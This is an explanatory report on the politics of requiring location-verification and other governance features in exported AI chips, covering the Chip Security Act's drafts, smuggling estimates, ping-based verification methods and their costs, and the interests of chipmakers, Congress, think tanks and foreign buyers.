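# The politics of requiring governance features in AI chips

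## What a chip mandate is and who can impose one

A chip mandate is a legal requirement that advanced AI chips carry a governance feature. Such a feature is a function in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) or its other software that lets an outside party verify or restrict where or how the chip works. As of 4 December 2026, the United States has no such law, but it may soon. Citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defense bill. The negotiators had not yet published the text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

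The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved chips there, often through shell companies in countries that are allowed to buy them. Sending legally exported chips on to a country or user barred from having them is usually called diversion. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Its range ran from tens of thousands to a million, so the central figure is very uncertain. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the government had no reliable way to know where chips went after the first export. The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap.

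### From checking a location to switching a chip off

Proposals differ widely in how much power they give the outside party, and people who argue about "chip tracking" often have different features in mind.

The mildest mandate is for location verification, which means checking, by any method, that a chip is at the location specified in its export license or sale. The method need not be electronic; an inspector with a list of serial numbers can do it. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for policymakers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several methods. Site visits work well but take so much labor that they suit only high-risk exports. Video walkthroughs cost less, but a dishonest owner can stage one or feed the inspector synthetic footage. Timed signals sent to the chip itself are cheap and nearly continuous, but there are also things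 they cannot detect.

Usage reporting requires more of the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a scheme in which the chip meters its own use, for example by counting clock cycles, and signs each reading with a private key unique to that chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that chip. A regulator could then check whether a developer had trained a model with more computation than the legal reporting threshold. An owner could evade the scheme by spreading the work over several data centers, or by adding irrelevant calculations so that it no longer looked like AI training.

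A limit on linking chips restricts what they can be used for, while a reporting requirement does not. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so a cap on the number that can be linked would block large training runs without affecting small jobs. O'Gara and colleagues consider two designs. In one, the maker ships a sealed group of chips that communicate quickly among themselves and only slowly with anything outside. In the other, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and refuses connections beyond a number that a regulator can raise or lower. Better methods of training across slow connections would weaken both. Such limits appeal to exporters because the limited chips could go to countries that would not get ordinary ones, a possibility raised in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT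 for AI* (2025).

A license to operate goes further still. The chip needs a digital key that allows a fixed amount of computation, and when it has used up that amount, it slows down or stops until the owner obtains another key. (This is unrelated to an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods.) To prevent forgery and reuse, each key carries the issuer's signature, a serial number that must be higher than the last one, and the identity of the one chip it unlocks. Intel already sells something like this through its On Demand program, in which customers pay for licenses that unlock certain functions of a chip.

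The most extreme of these features is remote disabling, or the "kill switch", which lets someone other than the owner stop the chip from working. It differs little from a license to operate, because whoever issues the license keys can stop a chip by not sending the next one. Geofencing, a related feature that sounds milder, makes a chip stop or slow down when it detects that it is in a forbidden country. Supporters make a commercial argument for even these features. O'Gara and colleagues reason that if Washington could deactivate a diverted chip, it would have less reason to restrict sales to the third countries that smugglers pass through. They also acknowledge that giving a regulator so much control carries risks, including surveillance and interference with lawful business.

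These features are hard to keep separate, which complicates the politics. As Burga points out, a location check does not reveal what a chip is computing. It also cannot stop the chip. But a government that knows where chips are is better placed to demand that some of them be shut down, and a foreign buyer has only American assurances that it will not do so. This is the source of the fear of a backdoor, a hidden or reserved means of access to a device that its owner does not control. The severe features can, however, be harder to add than the mild ones. AI Frontiers reports that a firmware update could enable timed location checks on existing chips, while secure geofencing might need more extensive changes. Features that require new silicon could take several years to reach production, and manufacturers will keep selling chips without them until then.

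### How ping-based location verification works

Ping-based location verification estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a message. A regulator, or a company acting for one, sets up servers called landmarks in data centers at known locations. A landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, a new message that the chip could not have prepared for. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip responded, and measures the round-trip time, which limits how far away the chip can be. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Satellite positioning would be simpler, but its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data center.

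*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the method relies on no signal traveling faster than light. In glass fiber, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending a challenge. A signal can cover at most 2,000 km of fiber in that time, and this includes the trip out and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. That excludes mainland China, whose nearest coast is more than 2,000 km away. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the distance, and the chip is probably a good deal closer because cables bend and routers take time.

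If the reply had taken 30 milliseconds, the chip could have been up to 3,000 km away, and the measurement could not have ruled out southern China. The method is harder to use near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. For places like that, O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding satellite links, which cost more and need an antenna at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the ping method's precision as relatively low, but this matters little if the only question is which country a chip is in and the border is far away.

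An owner who wants to cheat gains nothing by slowing the reply, because delay only widens the circle where the chip could be, and a circle that covers half the globe invites an investigation. Speeding the reply up is more useful. Some systems get tighter estimates by converting delay into distance using the typical speed of local internet traffic instead of the physical limit, which is the speed of light in fiber. A smuggler who rents a private line can beat the typical speed and make the chip seem nearer than it is. If the system uses the physical limit, this trick fails on ordinary fiber. A radio link at nearly the full speed of light could still beat that limit, but it would extend the chip's possible distance in the Singapore example only from 1,000 km to about 1,500 km, still short of China.

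The serious attack is to steal a chip's private key. If an owner can read the key and load it into a second device near the landmark, that device can respond in place of a chip already sent to China. James Petrie, of the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the silicon itself and very hard to get at, though according to the article, a motivated government might manage it.

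Even if no one tampers with the system, a chip can reply to a ping only when it has power and a connection. The method is therefore of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a shipment is easiest to divert. A landmark gets no reply from a chip that is switched off, broken, kept off the internet by its owner for security, or in a smuggler's crate, so these cases look the same. A missing reply can justify a visit, but it doesn't show that anyone has done anything wrong. Avellar therefore proposes using pings as a first filter and sending inspectors, or asking for video, when something looks odd.

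A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center without the chips leaving Malaysia. This practice, known as remote access, is a separate problem with its own rules, and even a perfect tracking system would not affect it.

### The legal routes to a requirement

There are five ways to create such a requirement. They differ mainly in how many chips they cover and how easy they are to undo.

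A statute passed by Congress is the most durable way to impose a chip mandate, since only another statute can repeal it, and the broadest, since it can apply to every covered chip (the advanced chips and systems in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090). A statute still leaves much to the executive. By Eastland's account, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism," so the law could lead to data center audits instead of new features in chips.

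The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, can act by rule. US law already gives Commerce broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Rules can take effect quickly, but they are also easy to reverse. Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The Biden administration's "diffusion" rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases, lasted four months before the Trump administration said it would rescind it. BIS could therefore probably require location checks without a new law, and the case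 for a statute is largely that BIS can't be relied on to impose the checks or keep them.

BIS can also attach conditions to individual export licenses. This needs no new rule, and BIS can fit the conditions to the buyer, requiring pings in one case and monthly video in another. But the conditions apply only to sales that need a license.

Governments can also promote a feature through their own purchasing. An agency can refuse to buy chips or cloud services that lack the feature, and if the contract is large enough, the supplier may find it cheaper to build the feature into all its products. This addresses smuggling only indirectly, because foreign companies buy the chips that get smuggled.

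Last, a seller can write the requirement into its own terms. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would make some overseas cloud providers use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a site has and where they are, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A seller can do this quickly and without a vote. But Nvidia is acting voluntarily, so it can narrow or drop the requirement, and the requirement does not bind AMD or any other chipmaker.

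Whichever route applies, Avellar names BIS, the exporting company, and independent auditors whom BIS would accredit as candidates to check compliance. No accreditation system exists. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. Even a strict requirement might rarely be checked if it depends on BIS staff visiting data centers.

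### How a chip bill passes, and why the defense bill matters

A chip bill follows the same path as any other. A member introduces it, a committee debates and amends it, and the full chamber votes. The other chamber must pass identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026), so one party can rarely pass them alone. Any bill that has not completed this process when a two-year Congress ends must start again in the next one.

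Most bills fail because Congress runs out of time to pass them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a House version six days later. After nearly nineteen months, the bill was still not law, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

Lawmakers often attach measures that would never get floor time of their own to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy for the year and has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its current version in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. In October the Senate version was still the text of its Armed Services Committee, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare with the House bill in *Important Asia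 Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators from the two chambers then settle on one text. Leaders of the committees that cover an addition's subject also have a say, and Scott's Banking Committee was the last to agree to the chip measures. Of the three chip measures, only the Chip Security Act concerns location. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict which chips companies may sell to China, and the Match Act would press allied countries to limit sales of chipmaking equipment.

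Once the text is final, members normally vote on the package as a whole, so a senator who dislikes chip tracking has to weigh it against a military pay raise, as does the president. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wanted more defense spending and money for the war in Iran, and would have to sign almost anything that came with them.

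The same process can remove a measure just as easily. Negotiators work in private, the White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage, and a provision can be dropped without a recorded vote. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

The defense bill, on which the chip provisions depend for now, may also be less likely to pass than usual. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key lawmakers fear it could fail for the first time in decades because of divisions over Iran and its price of more than $1 trillion. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took a first procedural step toward a package that could combine the defense bill with stopgap government funding. Current funding runs out on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End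 Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) quotes him as still negotiating.

### Chip controls since October 2022

The controls that a mandate would help enforce were first based on how powerful a chip was, and later also covered the countries it might pass through and the people who might rent it. Most of the dates below for events since December 2025 come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

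| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses to export the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extends the license requirement to dozens more countries. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the diffusion rule. |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration blocks sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, and then reverses itself. |
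| May 2025 | Commerce says it will rescind the diffusion rule. Lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act. |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Congress passes a defense bill without the GAIN AI Act. |
| March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a revised Chip Security Act. |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access by Chinese companies to chips in overseas data centers. It also blacklists Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling. |
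| 3 December 2026 | Scott agrees to the chip measures in the defense bill. |

### Who stands to gain or lose

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had got computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Scott said in opening the hearing that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged by country of destination. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (quoted in Newsroom America,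 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*). The Chinese government has denounced the chip measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Most of these parties have reasons both to support and to oppose a mandate. For example, a check that costs a chipmaker money may also win it permission to sell in places where Washington would otherwise block sales.

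| Actor | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD) | Approval for sales to countries that Washington suspects of leaking chips; a defense when chips go missing | Money spent on compliance; customers who fear a backdoor; any revenue that came, knowingly or not, from diverted chips |
| Cloud companies: the largest ("hyperscalers", such as Microsoft) and smaller specialists in renting AI chips ("neoclouds") | A way to prove that their overseas sites are clean | Confidentiality, if outsiders audit their sites; working time, if false alarms interrupt training; for some neoclouds, Chinese tenants |
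| Lawmakers in both parties | A say in decisions that Commerce now makes alone; a visible answer to smuggling | Credit, if smugglers beat the system or buyers turn to Chinese chips |
| BIS | Leads for its few investigators at low cost | Time and staff, since it must write the rules and act on the alerts |
| The White House | Safer export deals, in line with the "trust but verify" approach that its AI adviser David Sacks urged in 2025 | Freedom to loosen controls in trade talks with Beijing |
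| Think tanks | A working test of methods that they hope could one day verify international AI agreements | Credibility, if the methods fail in use |
| Foreign buyers outside China | Chips that they might otherwise not get | Privacy, and some independence from Washington |
| Chinese buyers | Little or nothing | Chips that now reach them through third countries |

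## Think tanks: how the idea reached Washington and what the evidence shows

Researchers at a few American think tanks worked out how to check the location of exported chips before any member of Congress proposed requiring such checks. In 2023 and 2024, most of them asked for measures milder than a mandate, such as a registry of exported chips or voluntary experiments by chipmakers. Later studies show fairly clearly that smuggling happens on a large scale and that pinging chips is a cheap way to look for it, but how much smuggling this would prevent is still a guess.

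### From a chip registry to a chip feature

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) examined chip smuggling in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. Its researchers guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year, and they expected far more to follow. They proposed a registry that would record the owner of every exported AI chip, with a duty to report any resale or loss. BIS would inspect a random sample of the registered chips every two weeks.

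Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. Suppose 1 million controlled chips are abroad and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them. A chip drawn at random has a 99 percent chance of being where it should be, and the chance that 229 randomly drawn chips are all in place is 0.99 to the power 229, or about 10 percent. An agency that checks 229 chips and finds none missing can therefore be 90 percent confident that fewer than 10,000 are missing. In general, the number of checks is ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S), where S is the stock of chips, N the number of missing chips worth detecting and p the confidence required. Repeating the checks every six months takes about 460 a year. If the stock grows to 10 million chips and the threshold stays at 10,000, it takes about 5,000 a year.

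This method shows whether there is large-scale smuggling, but it finds very few of the smuggled chips. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million and a full program $10 million to $12 million a year, mostly for staff in 30 US commercial offices around the world. To save on travel, owners would mail the selected chips to the nearest office at short notice. CNAS also wanted Congress to give BIS about $57 million more a year. It did not recommend any feature in the chip itself.

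BIS raised that possibility in the same month. When it tightened its export thresholds, it also asked the public for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train the most capable models. As an incentive, it suggested that a chip with a dependable limit might be exempt from controls that applied to an ordinary chip of the same power. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, responded with designs for building such limits into hardware.

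In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published a broader program through CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips*. They favored operating licenses that a chip would have to renew, and argued that useful governance features did not require backdoors or secret monitoring of users.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) then published a study devoted to location checks, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Aarne. Finding a chip anywhere in the world is hard, and they thought it needed more research, but showing that a chip is outside China is much easier, and they thought this was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. They advised against relying only on network addresses or on satellite positioning, which researchers had faked with about $200 of equipment. They suggested that chip designers try the method on the chips most at risk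 of diversion. They did not ask Congress for a law, and they left open who would run the checks and what oversight would prevent misuse.

A small group of people produced much of this work. Aarne wrote for both CNAS and IAPS, and Fist and Kulp commented on the IAPS paper, according to its acknowledgments. Agreement among the three institutions is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view independently.

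The idea entered a federal regulation in January 2025, in the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The rule let companies apply to become a National Validated End User, which allowed them to install large numbers of chips in countries that otherwise faced caps. BIS required applicants to be able to verify that the chips had stayed in the destination country, and it mentioned ping-based checks, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

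Neither step required a chipmaker to build anything. The request for comment sought ideas, and the Biden administration left office without creating the exemption. The diffusion rule's condition applied only to data center operators that sought a privileged status. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to start complying, so the condition produced no evidence about how well location checks work. The Chip Security Act then proposed requiring location checks for a whole class of exports.

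### How many chips smugglers move

In 2023, CNAS hoped smuggling could be held to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Most observers now think the number is far higher, but Nvidia disagrees and disputes that the trade matters at all.

Researchers can estimate how many AI chips have been diverted by adding up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, which gives a minimum, or by modeling how many they have missed. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does both. It counts in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. It found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Tavenner (2026), in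 *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone.

| Source | Period | Chips smuggled to China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, best guess in 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds, perhaps a few thousand |
| CNAS, forecast in 2023 | Each year, if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| CNAS, as reported by AI Frontiers | 2024 | About 100,000 (range: tens of thousands to a million) |
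| Epoch AI, documented cases | Through 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, modeled total | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024–2025 | More than 450,000 |

The rows do not all use the same unit, so they can't be compared exactly. The modeled totals also depend heavily on the share of the trade that is hidden, which nobody can observe. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether that share is 50 percent or 90 percent. Applied to Epoch AI's documented count, those shares would give totals of about 600,000 and 3 million.

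Trade records capture only a little of the trade in export-restricted AI chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes three routes into China. Chinese universities and research institutes buy some chips through local suppliers, and others pass through Southeast Asian countries. C4ADS traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million to institutional buyers over about seven months, and $13.4 million worth through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The third route, through companies with opaque ownership, accounts for most of the money. Kondi's study examines one importer with $4.6 billion in chips.

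Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor". A spokesperson said in October 2026 that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. But court cases include only the smugglers whom prosecutors have charged, and Epoch AI's count of documented smuggling alone equals about a quarter of the computing power that China got legally or made itself.

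### What pings would cost and how often they would err

IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen servers would cover the world, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers at the top of both ranges would cost $900,000 over three years. The figures, which Brass and Aarne call "extremely tentative", cover only the servers, not the cost of writing the firmware or paying people to follow up on alerts.

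This small number of servers is enough because the system only has to rule out that a chip is in China. Brass and Aarne give an example with real network data. A signal from a chip in Tokyo reaches a server in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which excludes China. If a Japanese buyer had resold the chip to Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 4,848 km away, so the test would not rule out China and the owner would have to explain the delay.

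The margin in the Tokyo case is thin. A smuggler with a radio link could beat a rule based on the speed of light in fiber. A regulator could guard against this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, but the limit for the same honest chip in Tokyo would then grow to about 1,400 km, and the circle would reach the Chinese coast. Brass and Aarne found in their trials that this stricter rule might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time, so it could flag many innocent owners.

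Internet routing makes this worse in some places. A message between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away, because the traffic takes a detour. An undated implementation plan builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It proposes that each server take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, and that the system flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. This deals with temporary congestion but helps less with permanent detours, such as when an internet provider sends domestic traffic through a neighboring country. For those, the plan proposes choosing server sites with the detours in mind.

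More servers also give better accuracy. The plan cites experiments that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 servers in Europe, and with similar precision using 450 in the United States. At the IAPS prices, all 530 servers would cost between about $4 million and $12 million over three years. That is several times the original estimate but still tiny compared with the price of the chips, so it is a poor reason to oppose a mandate. False alarms are a stronger objection, since each one takes up an investigator's time and tries a customer's patience.

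Ping checks are less effective against determined cheats. Brass and Aarne estimate that a private fiber line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, about 100 km away in Poland, would cost a smuggler between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a government could easily pay. They concede that no ping system would reliably stop an adversary that doesn't mind being caught, but compare the method to a spam filter, which is useful because most cheats are careless. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the quirks of its hardware instead of by a private key, which could be stolen. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests.

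### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough comparison came out in October 2026, after a House committee had approved the bill. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five ways of locating a chip: in-person inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network data or pings. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure against cheating and repeatable. By their account in Tavenner, only pings and in-person inspections currently meet all four tests. This counts against the 2023 CNAS plan, which relied on mail-in inspections to keep costs down.

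Network data failed on security because a chip's apparent location can be faked. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips whose internet addresses pointed to China, including 32 of the advanced B300 model. Lava cautioned that a proxy or tunnel could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China, The Vanguard USA reports. A smuggler could use the same method to make chips in China appear to be elsewhere.

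To compare the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would catch. Inspections did not catch more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one guess about prices or smuggling rates, but it still comes from a model, and the researchers say that pings have serious limitations. CSET concludes that the best arrangement is probably a ping system with a small number of physical inspections, and Feldgoise sees inspections as especially useful for following up on a lead.

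The reliability of inspections also depends on who does them. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections, but Nvidia and Super Micro, a company that builds servers around its chips, often leave these to local salespeople, who have an interest in making the next sale. In one US case, the defendants allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers. A chip's signed reply to a ping is harder to fake than a label, which is an advantage of pings apart from their price.

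The CSET researchers' advice to BIS may matter more for the bill than their ranking. They recommend that the agency at first let companies use any method that passes the four tests. Like the House committee's text, this would leave room for companies to use inspections alone. The researchers expect location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

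### Doubts about the benefit and the timing

Industry groups first objected to the timing. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CSET, working outside government, has since done part of that review, and its findings on feasibility are favorable. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet its location requirements (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). The request for standards is still reasonable because there is no agreed limit on how many false alarms a system may produce.

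*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues more broadly that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale because they sit inside servers in opaque facilities. This objection largely doesn't apply to a ping system, which needs only an occasional signed response from the chip and doesn't have to map the building around it. The commentary's stronger argument is that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. The studies of pings do not answer this objection, and the implementation plan explicitly excludes rented chips.

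Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Feldgoise would probably agree, since he says that preventing all smuggling is impossible and that the aim is to break up large rings. On that view, occasional smuggling does not show that the system has failed, but nobody has said how many smugglers it would have to catch to be worth having.

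The evidence is thinnest on the objection that a mandate would drive away foreign customers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, warns in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may turn to chipmakers in Europe or Israel if they come to associate American chips with built-in enforcement. The CSET simulations compare costs with chips caught, so they can't show how many sales a mandate would lose. Brass and Aarne expect the opposite effect, with location checks replacing some restrictions on whole countries, and O'Gara and colleagues think location reports could make compliance easier for honest owners. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how much foreign buyers trust the United States to do no more than check locations.

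## The Chip Security Act: what it requires and how its text changed

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, did not assure foreign buyers that the US government would only check chips' locations. It would have required the Commerce Department to study ways of altering smuggled chips, and it did not address kill switches. A July 2025 draft dropped the study and added a clause on kill switches. It also began to loosen the main requirement, to check chips' locations, so that an exporter might be able to comply by having someone visit the buyer and count the chips. Later versions kept that option. As of 4 December 2026, the version that negotiators had accepted for the defense bill had not been published.

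### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, followed on 15 May with the House bill, H.R. 3447 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). House records list seven original cosponsors: the Republicans John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood, and the Democrats Bill Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer. Including Huizenga, the bill had four backers from each party.

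H.R. 3447 gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with" a location verification mechanism before it was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that had left the United States in 2024 and stayed with its first buyer would therefore not have needed the mechanism.

The bill covered chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090, as well as products that the control list classifies elsewhere but that meet 3A090's performance thresholds, so a powerful enough gaming card could be covered. Cotton's bill covered the same two main categories. CSIS gives a somewhat looser account of what would satisfy it, including export certificates, software-based authentication and periodic check-ins with a server.

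Under the Act's main requirement, Commerce could mandate only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. Every published version of the requirement has kept that phrase. Commerce therefore could not use the requirement to demand a feature that engineers had yet to develop.

### From a feature in the chip to a choice of methods

H.R. 3447 already defined a chip security mechanism broadly. It could work through software, firmware or hardware, or it could be a "physical security mechanism", a term the bill did not explain. The requirement was narrower because chips had to be outfitted with the mechanism. Annual visits by an inspector would not fit that wording, so a maker would probably have had to add a feature or switch one on.

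A draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' revised *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and listed methods that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips
- ping-based location verification
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence

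This change of wording allowed methods that don't modify the chip, since a data center can secure its chips by counting them. Huizenga proposed adding nearly the same language to the 2025 defense bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which required only that the mechanism "permit" location verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee went further on 26 March 2026, when it approved a substitute without opposition. In the passage that Rehman quotes, the main requirement no longer includes the phrase "location verification". The mechanism must instead allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. Commerce would no longer need to know where a chip is, only that it is not somewhere forbidden. Pings and audits could meet this requirement equally well. The Congressional Budget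 Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers" as possible ways to comply.

Rehman points out that Commerce decides which of the methods an exporter must use. Commerce could require pings, or it could accept a yearly stock count, which would not require any new chip features. The committee's text would therefore create a chip mandate in the strict sense only if Commerce wrote its rule that way.

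This choice also affects which smugglers the Act could catch. The Act applies to exports, and an amendment that Huizenga drafted in June 2026 expressly exempts chips inside the United States. If Commerce required pings, chipmakers would probably put the firmware in all their chips, since one version is simpler to maintain than two. If a shell company then bought servers in Texas and smuggled them out, their chips could still answer a ping. If Commerce accepted audits instead, those servers would never appear on an auditor's list, because nobody had legally exported them.

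Huizenga offered that June amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the House defense bill. It is the most recent full text, and the table compares it with the earlier versions.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Drafts of July and August 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | 3A090 and 4A090, plus products under other headings that meet the same thresholds | The same, but Commerce may narrow the list to AI data center products | Advanced AI chips, in the Congressional Budget Office's summary | 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, for data centers only; central processors and network switch chips are exempt |
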